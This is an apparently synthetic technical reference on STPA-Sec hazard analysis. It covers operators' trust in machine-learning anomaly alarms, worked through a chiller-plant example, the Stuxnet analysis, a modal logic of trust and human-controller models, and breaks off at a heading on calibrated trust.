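# Control-room operators' trust in machine-learning alarms in STPA-Sec analysis

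## STPA-Sec, operators and learned alarms

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for working out how an attacker could cause losses in an engineered system, such as a power plant or an electricity grid. Analysts start with the losses that the system's owners cannot accept, then identify the commands that could lead to them, and consider attacks last. The method extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis used in industries including aviation, nuclear power and defence. Both methods treat people as part of the system, so a control-room operator who starts pumps, reads displays and answers alarms counts as a controller, as does the software that sets a motor's speed.

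Some alarms that reach operators now come from learned detectors, software that learns normal plant behaviour from data and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. An operator cannot check every alarm, or every hour of silence, against the machinery itself, and so has to trust the detector to some degree. Trust here means expecting the detector to raise an alarm when it should and stay silent otherwise. An attacker can exploit that expectation when it is wrong. An operator who assumes the plant is healthy because the detector is silent may leave a machine running while an attack destroys it. An operator who has seen forty false alarms in a month may dismiss a real one.

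### The four steps and what security adds

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, arguing that security and safety specialists share the job of preventing losses. They wanted a team of security, operations and domain experts to spend less effort on threats and more on the system's structure, which lets the system enter states that threats can exploit. The idea comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that treats accidents as failures of control. Under this model, a controller can cause a loss by giving the wrong command for the situation, even if no component has broken.

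The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the analysis in four steps. In *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, Khan (2019) applied them to a very small example, a fire sprinkler.

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to anything that the stakeholders value, from human life to reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. For the sprinkler, the loss is a burning building and the hazard is a fire that the system does not suppress in time. Turning a hazard round gives a first constraint, a requirement that blocks the loss: the system must suppress fires in time.
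2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of all controllers, human and automatic, with commands running downward and feedback running upward. Each controller has a process model, meaning what it believes about the state and behaviour of the thing it controls, and some rule for choosing commands. For a person the process model is the mental model, and the rule is a mixture of procedure and judgement.
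3. **Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Whether it is unsafe depends on the context. Starting the sprinkler is harmless in itself, but starting it long after the smoke appears leads to the hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts then ask why a controller would give the unsafe command, or why a safe command would not take effect. In Khan's example an attacker feeds false readings to the sprinkler controller, which therefore has a wrong model of the room.

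Two rules of the method matter for operators. First, an arrow in the control structure means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands are obeyed or that feedback is accurate, because later steps examine those assumptions. Second, an unsafe control action must describe the real state of the plant, not the controller's beliefs about it. "The operator leaves the pump running while it overheats" is a proper entry at step three, but adding "because the screen looks normal" would mix in a cause. Causes belong to step four, so an operator's trust in a detector enters the analysis there.

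Security changes little in this procedure. Leveson and Thomas keep steps two and three the same as for safety, and at step one the stakeholders may choose different losses. At step four, analysts ask an extra question at each place where they look for causes. They ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the controller's decision rules, whether one could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback or the command on its way to the process, and whether one could act on the physical process.

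Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brake controller that fails to brake on landing because its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. This can happen when a wet runway lets the wheels slide without turning, or when a sensor is broken. Including security in the analysis adds another possible cause, an adversary who falsifies the wheel-speed signal. The unsafe action and the error in the process model are the same in each case, and the remedy is often the same too. Khan goes further and assumes from the start that the attacker is already inside the system, which shifts the focus from keeping intruders out to limiting the damage they can do.

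The extra questions do not cover all the ways a mental model can go wrong. The *STPA Handbook* lists four: the controller receives incorrect feedback, misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, does not receive feedback when needed, or needs feedback that the design does not provide. The adversary question is about the feedback. No question addresses a person who receives a correct signal and disregards it, although an attacker might have helped cause this. The closest is the question about decision rules, because Leveson and Thomas count training, procedures and past experience among the things that shape a human controller's decisions. An analyst could record a history of false alarms under that question, but nothing in the procedure prompts the analyst to do so.

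Step four is the least structured part of the method. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposed a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the fixed syntax of unsafe control actions. His reasons were that new practitioners can get stuck at this step and that reviewers need a way to find gaps.

### The chiller plant

In *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, Khan and Madnick (2020) applied the steps to a real type of plant, and the rest of this reference uses their example. They call their method cybersafety and describe it as a refinement of STPA-Sec. At the time, they had found no detailed published application of STPA-Sec to industrial control systems.

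The plant supplies chilled water to cool the buildings of a large facility. It has six steam-powered chillers and eight electric ones, and the analysis concerns the electric ones. In each, a motor turns a compressor, which pumps refrigerant around a circuit to carry heat out of the water. Chillers are expensive to break. An accident with one at Los Alamos in 1997, unrelated to any attack, cost $3.2 million.

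Khan and Madnick name two losses: physical damage to critical equipment (L-1) and loss of the mission, meaning the plant can no longer provide chilled water (L-2). The most important of their three hazards here is H-1, operation of the chiller beyond its normal limits of temperature, pressure, load or flow. The other two concern steps in the wrong order and timing violations, such as starting up before the lubricating oil is ready.

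At the bottom of the control structure, a drive sets the speed of the compressor motor. The chiller controller, a small industrial computer, sends the drive the speed needed to keep the water at its set temperature. Above it, a distributed control system coordinates pumps, valves and cooling towers, gathers the plant's data and raises alarms. The operator sees all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, and can send settings and overrides through it. Plant engineers approve the operator's procedures. Operations management oversees the engineers and the operator, and company leadership and regulators oversee management.

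The published control structure already includes a data-driven advisory system, although it advises on cost and raises no alarms. This energy management system, run by an outside contractor, combines plant data with weather and fuel prices and uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points.

The operator's duties in this structure are to:

- bring chillers and boilers on line to meet demand;
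- monitor the system for abnormalities;
- respond to alarms and faults and take corrective action;
- give permissions and overrides;
- shut equipment down in an emergency.

Compressor motors have critical speeds at which the machine resonates. Engineers normally program the drive to skip over these speeds, because a motor that stays at one can do considerable damage to its bearings and shaft. Khan and Madnick's first unsafe control action is therefore that the chiller controller does not increase the speed when the compressor is running at a critical speed. Speeding up is safer because it takes the motor through the resonance quickly.

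Khan and Madnick offer three scenarios. In the first, a malicious agent alters the critical speeds stored in the drive, which is possible because this type of drive accepts such changes over the network. In the second, a maintenance contractor unknowingly brings in malware. In the third, an attacker overrides the operator's legitimate speed settings with harmful ones, and the operator does not notice. They give three possible causes for this last failure. The operator may not know each machine's critical speeds, or may rely only on the screen while the attacker manipulates what it shows. The attacker may also have corrupted the operator's list of critical speeds, which the plant kept online with no paper copy.

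To address these causes, Khan and Madnick propose training, a printed list in the control room, and a second reading of compressor speed that reaches the operator by a separate path, such as a camera pointed at a speed sensor's readout. A new procedure would require the operator to compare the two readings and shut the chiller down if they disagree. They also trace the drive's weakness to a management decision to allow that type of drive.

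This demonstration is persuasive but narrow. The published table of unsafe control actions has ten entries, all for one controller's command to increase compressor speed. The operator's own commands do not get the same treatment, and the operator appears only as part of the explanation for what the chiller controller does.

### How a learned detector produces an alarm

A conventional alarm goes off when a single reading, such as discharge pressure, passes a fixed limit. A learned detector uses many readings together to detect departures from the usual relations between them. For example, motor current normally rises with compressor speed, so a rise in current while the speed stays flat may be abnormal even if each reading is within its own limit.

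To build a learned alarm, engineers collect readings from a period that they take to be normal and fit a model to them, often a neural network. There are two common designs. A prediction model takes the readings of the last few minutes or hours and computes what the next ones should be. A reconstruction model compresses the current readings into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the originals from them. Because it was fitted to normal data, it rebuilds familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly.

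Either way the result is an expected value for every sensor, and the software subtracts it from the actual reading to get an error. Sensors differ in units and in noise, so it divides each error by the size of error that is usual for that sensor. A typical score is the average of the squares:

s = (1/n) × Σ [(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) / σᵢ]²

Here n is the number of sensors, xᵢ is the reading of sensor i, x̂ᵢ is the expected value and σᵢ is the usual error. If the model expects a motor current of 200 amperes and is usually off by 4, a reading of 202 adds 0.25 to the sum and a reading of 212 adds 9. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In many designs, the score must first stay above the threshold for several readings in a row.

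Engineers have to choose the threshold because the data don't determine it. They commonly look at the scores of normal data that they kept out of the fitting and pick a value that few of them exceed. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the detector computes a score every minute and one normal score in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, so the operator can expect about ten crossings a week when nothing is wrong. A higher threshold that only one normal score in 10,000 exceeds reduces this to about one a week, but the detector then misses every real problem whose score falls between the two thresholds.

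The detector's score measures how much the readings differ from the training data, not how dangerous the plant's condition is. A heat wave, a new pump or a rare combination of chillers can raise the score even when nothing is wrong. The score stays low when a dangerous condition produces readings that resemble the training data, which will happen if the "normal" period used for training contained a fault that nobody noticed. The score also depends only on the readings, so if somebody has falsified them, it reflects the falsified values rather than the plant's actual condition.

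### Errors of the detector and habits of the operator

A detector can raise an alarm when there is no real problem (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a miss). Adjusting its threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

Compliance and reliance on silence are separate operator habits, and one person can have either without the other. Compliance means acting when the detector raises an alarm. Reliance on silence means holding back from checks or action because the detector has raised no alarm. An operator may go to the machine at every alarm and still make every hourly round. Another may have stopped answering alarms but feel free to skip a round when the detector is quiet.

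For a compressor that might be at its critical speed, the possibilities are these:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressor at critical speed** | Correct alarm. Compliance protects the machine. | Miss. Reliance on silence leaves it running. |
| **Compressor within limits** | False alarm. Compliance may stop a healthy chiller. | Correct silence. Reliance on silence saves effort. |

Each habit helps in one row and does harm in the other, and the operator does not know which row applies.

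Trust underlies both habits but is not the same as either. Operators may comply with an alarm they do not believe because the procedure demands it, or rely on silence only because they lack time to check. They can also trust a detector too much in one respect and too little in another, for example by taking silence at face value while ignoring alarms. A standard description of trust, though useful, misses this because it treats trust as one quantity. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review of automation in drug production, describes operators as misusing automation when their trust exceeds its capabilities and disusing it when its capabilities exceed their trust. The review also reports that operators used to simple control loops sometimes switch off advanced process control because they do not understand or trust what it does.

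### A detector in the chiller plant

Khan and Madnick's plant has no learned detector. The one described next was added for this reference, and the unsafe control actions below do not come from their paper either.

Suppose the plant buys a learned detector for its electric chillers. The detector reads refrigerant temperatures and pressures, water temperatures and flows, oil temperature and pressure, and compressor speed from the distributed control system. It shows its alarms on the operator's screen but cannot change a speed or stop a machine. In the control structure, it therefore has an advisory role beside the energy management system, with an arrow to the operator and none to the chillers. A supplier fits the model, and a plant engineer approves the threshold.

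Some analysts might prefer to draw the alarm as ordinary feedback from the plant, but the choice makes little difference. Leveson and Thomas observe that a mistake of this kind in the diagram rarely affects the results, since a missing or late signal appears at either step three or step four. The source of the data matters far more. In this version of the plant, the detector and the operator's screen use the same readings, so an attacker who falsifies those readings affects both at once. The false readings would not directly affect a detector with its own sensors.

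The operator's most important command is to shut a chiller down. Going through the four types of unsafe control action gives at least three entries:

- **O-1:** The operator does not shut down the chiller while its compressor is running at a critical speed [H-1].
- **O-2:** The operator shuts down a chiller that is running within its limits while the facility needs its cooling. The remaining chillers must then carry a load beyond their capacity [H-1].
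- **O-3:** The operator shuts down the chiller too late, after the compressor has run at a critical speed long enough to damage its bearings [H-1].

The fourth type, stopping too soon or too late, does not apply to a command the operator gives once. O-1 and O-3 lead to damaged equipment. O-2 can lead to a loss of chilled water, which an attacker may want just as much.

The detector gives each entry new causes at step four, and the four kinds of flawed process model in the *STPA Handbook* cover them fairly well. A false alarm is incorrect feedback and can lead to O-2. A correct alarm that the operator dismisses is correct feedback ignored, and leads to O-1 or O-3. A miss is feedback that does not arrive when needed. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may then assume a default value, as an operator does when reading "no alarm" as "normal". Feedback may also be missing from the design,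 for example if the screen does not show whether the detector has found nothing or has stopped running.

These categories do not explain how the operator came to assume that default or ignore that alarm. Later extensions of STPA include a more detailed model of the human controller to help explain this.

### The state of the published work

The search for this report found no published STPA-Sec study that models operators' trust in a learned detector. The search was thin for work published after 2023, so a recent study may well exist. The closest work falls into two groups with little overlap: hazard analyses that include machine learning or operators, and research on trust that includes no hazard analysis.

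In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for papers that apply STPA to systems with machine-learning components and kept 31 of an initial 144. Most often these papers study autonomous road vehicles, followed by ships, drones and robots. None studies an industrial plant or an electricity grid. Five of the 31 treat security alongside safety, four of them on autonomous vehicles and one in aeronautics. The paper most relevant to operators combines STPA with a method for estimating human reliability to study how people's actions affect the risk on autonomous ships. It covers safety and reliability and does not consider an attacker.

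Qi and colleagues object that most papers in this literature model the system only in operation, although the root cause of a machine-learning failure may lie in the model's data, training or architecture. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of the model's life, from data preparation to deployment, and also covers the layers inside the model. In the chiller plant, it would add the supplier who fits the model and the engineer who approves the threshold to the diagram as controllers with their own unsafe control actions. This would improve the analysis because those two people largely decide how many false alarms and misses the operator has to deal with. The operator's reaction to those errors would still need separate treatment.

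Khan and Madnick also belong to this first group. They include the attacker, the plant and an operator who relies on one manipulated display, but they do not consider whether the operator trusts the energy management system's recommendations.

There is much more research on trust, but most of it concerns other settings. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) covers models of people that engineers could use to formally verify a design. It finds many conceptual models of trust in automation but only a few computational ones. One of these represents an operator's repeated choice between manual and automatic control as a random process with memory of earlier choices, and it reproduces several relations between trust, self-confidence and reliance found in experiments. However, choosing between control modes is quite different from deciding whether to believe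 an alarm.

The closest setting is the electricity grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition in which software agents ran a simulated network and had to warn a human operator in time when they predicted trouble. The design accounted for the operator's mental workload and ability to deal with the problem. But most of the alarms followed fixed rules, and the paper leaves learned alarms to future work.

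Some experiments have measured how drivers' trust changes as alarms come and go. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), 19 participants each completed 16 trials. Trust fell soon after 25.2% of false alarms but rose after 18.5% of them. Trials in which the alarm did not activate hurt trust more than those in which it did. A study of 19 people in cars is weak evidence about control rooms, where an operator may use the same detector for years and may never learn that it missed something.

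## The view that false readings are the root of operator error

An operator who leaves the chiller running because the screen shows a normal compressor speed has reasoned correctly, even if the displayed speed is false. Any competent person would have done the same. On this view, "operator error" is only the last step in a chain of causes that began with a corrupted signal, and the remedy is to protect the readings on their way to the operator and check them before anyone acts on them.

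The view is also attractive for practical reasons. Engineers can test whether a cable runs separately from the plant network or whether a message carries a valid signature. Testing whether an operator trusts a screen to the right degree is much harder. A secure reading also helps every operator, whatever their experience.

### Five threats to one control loop

The best-known supporting case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran while false readings hid the damage from the plant's operators. Nourian and Madnick analysed the attack in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems* (2014) using CAST, a method related to STPA that works backward from a past loss.

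The operator's loop is at the top of the control structure. The operator enters a command, such as an increase in centrifuge speed, through a graphical interface, which passes it to the supervisory control system (SCADA). SCADA directs the controllers on the machines. The results return to the operator, who verifies them before the next operation begins. If those results are wrong, the operator may issue the wrong next command.

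Nourian and Madnick name five threats. The counterparts in the right-hand column are constructed examples and do not come from their paper.

| | Threat in the Stuxnet analysis | Counterpart in the chiller plant |
|---|---|---|
| **T1** | Controllers receive fake results | The screen shows a normal compressor speed while the motor is at a critical speed |
| **T2** | The system carries out the attacker's commands instead of the operator's | The drive holds a speed that no operator or controller requested |
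| **T3** | Malicious operations stay hidden from the controllers | The distributed control system has no trace of the altered speed |
| **T4** | The whole system is blind to what the machines are doing | No controller at any level receives the true speed |
| **T5** | Results arrive late | The true speed reaches the screen after the bearings are damaged |

T2 is about commands, and the other four are about feedback. Stuxnet did not directly use T5, delay, but Nourian and Madnick include it because the software sat between the controllers and the machines and could have held results back.

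Each threat has a matching constraint. For T1, the constraint is that controllers must receive correct results, because operators cannot react properly without them. The plant's designers assumed that correct results would always be available, so they provided no proper step to verify them. Nourian and Madnick add that a traditional failure analysis, which examines components one at a time, would not have flagged a malicious speed request from an authorised source, because every component involved was working.

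They propose that components authenticate each other and communicate over secure channels. They also propose verifying the requested operation by simulating it and comparing the simulated results with the reported ones. They favour placing such checks low in the hierarchy, close to the machines, where fewer components are involved.

The simulation check matters here because a learned detector works in much the same way, by comparing readings with expected values. Nourian and Madnick describe the plant as already having an automatic check of this kind, which seems to conflict with their finding that the plant lacked result verification. Most likely, the check used results that had already passed through the compromised part of the system. False results that show the requested operation going to plan will match a simulation of that operation, so comparing them with expected values will not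 expose them.

Authentication is similarly limited, because a signature shows which component sent a message but not whether that component's software is intact. Stuxnet's components passed as legitimate parts of the system, so Nourian and Madnick list checks that software is authentic among the missing controls.

The analysts found 35 threats across the control loops. They attribute these to missing checks on inputs and outputs, on the senders and receivers of commands, on software and on communication channels, and to a failure to predict effects from other loops. None of these causes concerns the operator's judgement. That fits the view that false readings are the root of the problem, but the analysts started from an attack known to involve false readings and drew their threats partly from it. In the journal version, Nourian and Madnick (2015) conclude that designers could have addressed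 the vulnerabilities. Hindsight makes that conclusion easier to reach, and the analysis cannot show that a team without it would have found the same threats.

### When the operator has no time to judge

In *Cybersafety*, Khan and Madnick instead considered an attack that had not happened. They analysed electricity generation at an industrial facility of the same type as the one that houses the chiller plant. Its 21-megawatt gas turbine generator supplies about 60 percent of the site's electricity. An automatic voltage regulator controls the generator's voltage by adjusting its excitation, the supply to the winding that produces its magnetic field.

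Unsafe commands from this regulator could destroy the generator in seconds, for example by causing overexcitation. This happens when the ratio of voltage to frequency exceeds the design limit. The iron core then cannot carry all the magnetic flux, and the excess overheats parts that were not designed to carry it. Khan and Madnick cite 12 seconds as the time a generator can typically tolerate this with a full-load field and no load. An operator could hardly notice the problem, work out its cause and respond in that time, even with perfect readings.

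They found that the plant had no relay to protect against this condition. Such a relay costs about $6,000. A turbo-generator costs about $11 million, and the outage would cost several million more in repairs and lost revenue. Traditionally, only generators above 100 megawatts have this protection.

On purchase prices alone, the relay is worth buying if its chance of saving the generator during its service life exceeds about 1 in 1,800. This figure is rough because the $11 million comes from a page about a different turbine model. Khan and Madnick also do not estimate how likely an attack is. The gap is wide enough that better figures would probably not change the decision.

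The relay protects the machine regardless of what the operator believes. Khan and Madnick also recommend interlocks that tie the generator's voltage to its frequency and to the state of its circuit breaker, so that overexcitation cannot occur. The relay and the interlocks still depend on accurate measurements, but no one has to interpret those measurements.

The operator appears in four of their loss scenarios:

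- An attacker injects false feedback that convinces the operator that the regulator has malfunctioned. The operator permits a manual override, which the attacker then exploits.
- The plant engineer gives the operator an incorrect procedure.
- An attacker changes the voltage settings in a procedure of which the control room has no paper copy.
- Poor training and the lack of a policy on sharing plant information give an attacker a foothold in the network.

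In the first three scenarios, the operator acts on bad information, as the view predicts. The first also shows that false readings can prompt a harmful action as well as prevent a useful one. For that scenario, Khan and Madnick recommend an out-of-band voltage reading, which reaches the operator by a path separate from the normal control channel.

However, they blame the first scenario not only on false feedback but also on a poor security culture and a management focus on keeping the plant running, which pushes the operator to solve the problem without calling an engineer. A second voltage reading would expose the deception if the operator took the time to look at it, but the pressure to act quickly would remain.

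### Trust as a premise

A formal model makes it easier to see what securing the feedback changes and what it leaves alone. Howser and McMillin (2014), in *A Modal Model of Stuxnet Attacks on Cyber-physical Systems*, represented the deceived operator in modal logic, a branch of logic that can express what someone believes as well as what is true. They call trust in the system "key to the success of the attack". Howser (2014), in *Multiple security domain nondeducibility in cyber-physical systems*, sets out the logic in detail. Three of its operators matter here:

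- **Bᵢφ:** i believes that φ is true.
- **Iᵢⱼφ:** j has reported to i that φ is true.
- **Tᵢⱼφ:** i trusts a report from j that φ is true.

One axiom connects them:

(Bᵢ Iᵢⱼφ ∧ Tᵢⱼφ) → Bᵢφ

Under the trust axiom, if i believes that j has reported φ, and trusts j's report about φ, then i believes φ. In the chiller plant, i could be the operator, j the screen, and φ "the compressor speed is within limits". An operator who trusts a screen showing a normal speed will believe φ. The axiom does not require φ to be true, so the operator will believe it even if the motor is at a critical speed.

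The second part of the model explains why the operator cannot discover the error. Howser calls the condition multiple security domains nondeducibility. In its simplest form, it holds in a state w of the system when

(φ xor ¬φ) ∧ ¬∃Vᵢ(φ, w)

Here the valuation function Vᵢ returns the value of φ as seen by i. The speed is either within limits or not, but the operator cannot tell which. This condition helps a defender who wants to keep outsiders from learning what happened inside a system, but in an attack like Stuxnet it helps the attacker, because the operator is the one who cannot work out what happened.

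The defender should therefore give the operator or the control system enough additional information to settle the question. Kimball, McMillin and Chow propose doing this with invariants in *Secure Algorithms for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Invariants are relations that must hold while the system works properly, and some come from physics. Conservation of energy, for example, requires the power entering and leaving a section of an electricity grid to balance after losses, so a false report from one point can conflict with true reports from its neighbours.

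The axiom has two premises, so a defender could block the false belief either by preventing the false report or by persuading the operator not to trust it. Kimball and colleagues aim for security "without relying on trust", and this seems the right choice for readings, because an operator who trusted no reading could not run a plant.

Howser's model is less suited to alarms. In it, trust is a premise that either holds or does not, and no axiom makes trust rise or fall with experience, so forty false alarms in a month would leave it unchanged. Howser also assumes, for simplicity, that anyone who trusts a positive report from a source will trust a negative one. For a detector, this would wrongly imply that operators who comply with its alarms also rely on its silence.

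Analysts of learned detectors could use the logic's distinction between Iᵢⱼ¬φ, which means that j has reported that φ is false, and ¬Iᵢⱼφ, which means that j has not reported φ. If φ is "the chiller is behaving abnormally", a detector that shows a current "no abnormality found" message provides the first. A blank alarm list provides only the second, and the axiom gives the operator no reason to believe anything on that basis. Experiments are needed to find out how operators actually respond to a blank list.

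### A detector on the same sensors as the display

A learned detector bought as the missing check on the readings would not work as intended in the constructed version of the chiller plant, because the detector and the screen both take their data from the distributed control system.

This is easy to overlook in the control structure because two arrows reach the operator, one from the distributed control system and one from the detector, and they look like two sources of information. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, would help here. Khan and Madnick describe its core contribution as mapping the abstract control loops to physical components and defining security constraints for those components.

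Applied to compressor speed, the mapping might produce these two paths:

- **Display:** speed sensor, chiller controller, plant network, distributed control system, screen.
- **Detector:** speed sensor, chiller controller, plant network, distributed control system, detector, screen.

The paths separate only at the distributed control system. If a speed reading is falsified before that point and still looks normal, the detector raises no alarm, and an operator who takes the silence as confirmation has two false readings that agree. The plant Khan and Madnick describe has a simpler form of this weakness, because its distributed control system is responsible for both the operator's data and the conventional alarms.

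Suppose that when a compressor is at a critical speed, the screen wrongly looks normal one time in 20, and the detector wrongly stays silent one time in 20. If these errors were independent, they would occur together one time in 400. If the screen and detector use the same false values, so that the detector is silent whenever the screen wrongly looks normal, the errors occur together one time in 20. An operator who counts the silence as independent evidence would then think the chance that both are wrong is 20 times smaller than it is.

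This is the worst case. If only the speed is false and the refrigerant pressures and water temperatures are true, the readings may no longer fit together, and the detector may raise an alarm. The detector then acts as an invariant, although the relation it checks was learned from data, not derived from physics. The protection depends on how many of the detector's inputs remain true. A supplier's test on faults in data that has not been falsified does not measure this protection.

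False readings can also make a healthy chiller look abnormal, which triggers the detector's alarm. A careful operator checks the alarm against the screen, but the screen shows the same false readings, so the operator shuts the chiller down while the facility needs its cooling (O-2).

The scenario leads to a design constraint: for each dangerous condition, the detector must receive at least one relevant reading by a path the display does not use. For a critical speed, that reading could come from a separate vibration sensor on the compressor, wired directly to the detector. Khan and Madnick propose a procedural check that serves the same purpose, in which the operator compares a second speed reading with the screen. Without either safeguard, a learned detector gives the operator another reason to believe the display but little protection if the display is false.

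### A true alarm from authentic readings

The view is harder to defend when an operator errs even though the readings are true. Suppose every reading in the chiller plant is authentic and arrives on time. The compressor settles at a critical speed because an attacker has altered the drive's settings. The detector raises a correct alarm, but the operator, who has answered many false alarms from it that month, assumes this is another and leaves the chiller running (O-1).

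Controllers receive correct results throughout, as the constraint requires, yet the plant still suffers the loss. In Howser's logic, the detector has reported the abnormality, but the premise that the operator trusts the detector is missing, so it does not follow that the operator believes the report. The remedies for T1 would not have prevented the loss.

Supporters of the view could reply that the earlier false alarms were also false readings, so the root cause is still bad feedback. This reply has some merit, since an operator with a more accurate detector would have had less reason to dismiss the alarm. But securing the data does not prevent false alarms that arise from authentic readings, such as those in a heat wave. And if "false reading" includes last month's false alarms, the explanation depends on what the operator came to believe because of them.

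A stronger reply is to take the decision away from the operator, as the relay does for the generator. This is sensible for critical speeds. Engineers know them in advance, so a separate device could measure the motor's speed and stop it if it stays at one of them. Giving a learned detector the same power would be much riskier. Normal readings cross the hypothetical threshold used earlier about ten times a week, and automatic shutdowns at that rate would themselves threaten the supply of chilled water. Plants buy learned detectors largely to catch conditions that no fixed rule covers, and a person still has to decide whether to act on those alarms.

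## The view that operators' beliefs about the detector need their own analysis

Suppose the detector correctly raises the same alarm on Monday and Tuesday nights, from identical readings, because a compressor has settled at a critical speed. Monday's operator shuts the chiller down because he has heard that the supplier refitted the model last week to cure its false alarms. A different operator, just back from leave, is on duty on Tuesday and remembers the forty false alarms of the month before, so he acknowledges the alarm and leaves the chiller running.

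The readings cannot explain the difference, but a note about the refit might have prevented it. Supporters of this view can accept that false readings matter. They add that operators give different commands in response to the same feedback, true or false, depending on what they think of its source, so an analysis that examines only the feedback will miss some of the remedies.

Wrong beliefs about automation have contributed to real accidents. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) examines the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214. The pilot raised the nose at low airspeed with the engines at idle, believing that the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, would "wake up" and add power, but it was in a mode in which it would not. Thomas's 25 recommendations include a clear indication of when this protection is available, and training on its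 limits. Neither would make the airspeed reading more accurate. An operator who relies on the absence of an alarm similarly assumes that the automation will step in when needed.

### From added causes to a model of the operator

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have extended STPA several times to explain such behaviour. Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, added two categories of cause, making five in all. The new categories are flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and inappropriate affordance of action (an affordance is an action that a person's surroundings make possible). Thornberry also reframed three of the five categories around process states, the properties of the system and its environment that affect whether a command is safe. He then reworked an earlier analysis of the In-Trail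 Procedure, a proposed manoeuvre for aircraft, and found further causes and new instances of unsafe control actions.

Both added categories fit the chiller plant. The operator may miss the alarm because it is one line in a long list. If acknowledging it takes one click and shutting the chiller down takes several screens, the display makes the unsafe response easier. But "flawed interpretation" could describe an operator who misreads the alarm or one who reads it correctly and doesn't believe it. Clearer wording might prevent misreading but would do little about disbelief.

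France and Thomas (2017) offered a model that separates these cases in *Engineering for Humans*. It divides what happens between a signal and a command into three parts: updating the process model, the process model itself, and choosing an action. The aim is to understand why an unsafe action may have looked appropriate to the person at the time. They demonstrated the model on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, by examining how pilots control pitch while recovering from a stall. In a thesis from the same year, *Engineering for humans*, France explained that the model was needed because STPA required analysts to consider how conditions lead people into error but gave them little guidance on why people behave as they do, and because no earlier extension had won wide acceptance.

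### A driver who does not brake

The model is easiest to follow in a case from the car industry. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that parks a car with varying amounts of help from the driver. In its example of an unsafe control action, the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle.

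They first list the driver's beliefs that bear on this action: whether the parking system is on, whether the computer is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Each belief can be wrong. The driver may think the system is on when it has switched itself off, or expect it to brake when it will not. The driver may also see the obstacle without realising the car will hit it.

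The next step is to ask how a wrong belief arose. A driver may wrongly think the system is on because they didn't notice it switch itself off, or because they noticed the change but didn't understand it. A louder signal would help only in the first case.

Finally, they suppose that the driver knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that an obstacle is in the way, but still does not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the computer to act. An analyst who looked only for wrong beliefs about the car and the obstacle would miss that last driver.

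Green and colleagues also treat ignorance as a belief. A driver who believes there is no pedestrian has no reason to look, but a driver who knows they don't know whether there is one may check.

They compared four designs. With only the steering automated, they found 47 unsafe control actions, 42 of them the driver's. When the car also braked, accelerated, changed gear and watched for obstacles, they found 72, 44 of them the driver's. Automating the driver's tasks therefore did not remove the driver from the analysis, and a detector that only advises is even less likely to remove the operator. The counts do not measure risk, since a system with more functions gives analysts more to list.

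### What the chiller operator needs to believe

A 2022 trade column in Water Online proposed using the method to study how plant operators respond to abnormal events. The chiller plant application below is hypothetical, including everything in its table.

Three of the operator's beliefs have close counterparts in the parking case. The compressor's state corresponds to the obstacle, whether the detector is working corresponds to whether the parking system is on, and the faults the detector covers correspond to what the driver expects the computer to handle. The likely cause of an alarm has no counterpart, because the computer in the parking example fails to react.

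| | Belief about | What may be true | Wrong belief that can lead to O-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B-1** | The compressor's state | It is running at a critical speed | "The compressor is within its limits" |
| **B-2** | Whether the detector is working | It stopped receiving data at midnight | "It is running and has found nothing" |
| **B-3** | Which faults the detector covers | It covers oil and refrigerant faults but not a compressor that lingers at a critical speed | "It would catch anything wrong with the compressor" |
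| **B-4** | The likely cause of an alarm | The machine's behaviour has changed | "The hot weather has set it off again" |

The detector has a gap in coverage at B-3 even though it reads compressor speed. A motor passes through its critical speeds every time it starts, so those speeds appear in the training data. If the model compares only readings taken at the same moment, a compressor at a critical speed may look like one that is starting up. The danger comes from how long the compressor stays at that speed, which such a model does not check. A vibration sensor might reveal the resonance, but this detector has none.

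The operator's decision to stop the chiller depends most directly on belief B-1. The other three beliefs determine what the operator can conclude about the compressor from an alarm or silence. Silence is evidence that the speed is safe only if the detector is working and covers the fault in question, and the more likely other causes of an alarm are, the less it indicates a fault. An analyst who treats the process model as the operator's picture of the chiller will record B-1 but may omit the other three.

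Here too, an operator who is unsure whether the detector covers critical speeds is safer than one who is wrong about it, because the unsure operator has a reason to look at the speed reading.

An attacker could also corrupt B-3 without tampering with a sensor or the detector. In Khan and Madnick's chiller analysis, the attacker alters the operator's online list of critical speeds. An attacker could likewise alter an online document that describes which faults the detector covers.

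### Calibrated trust

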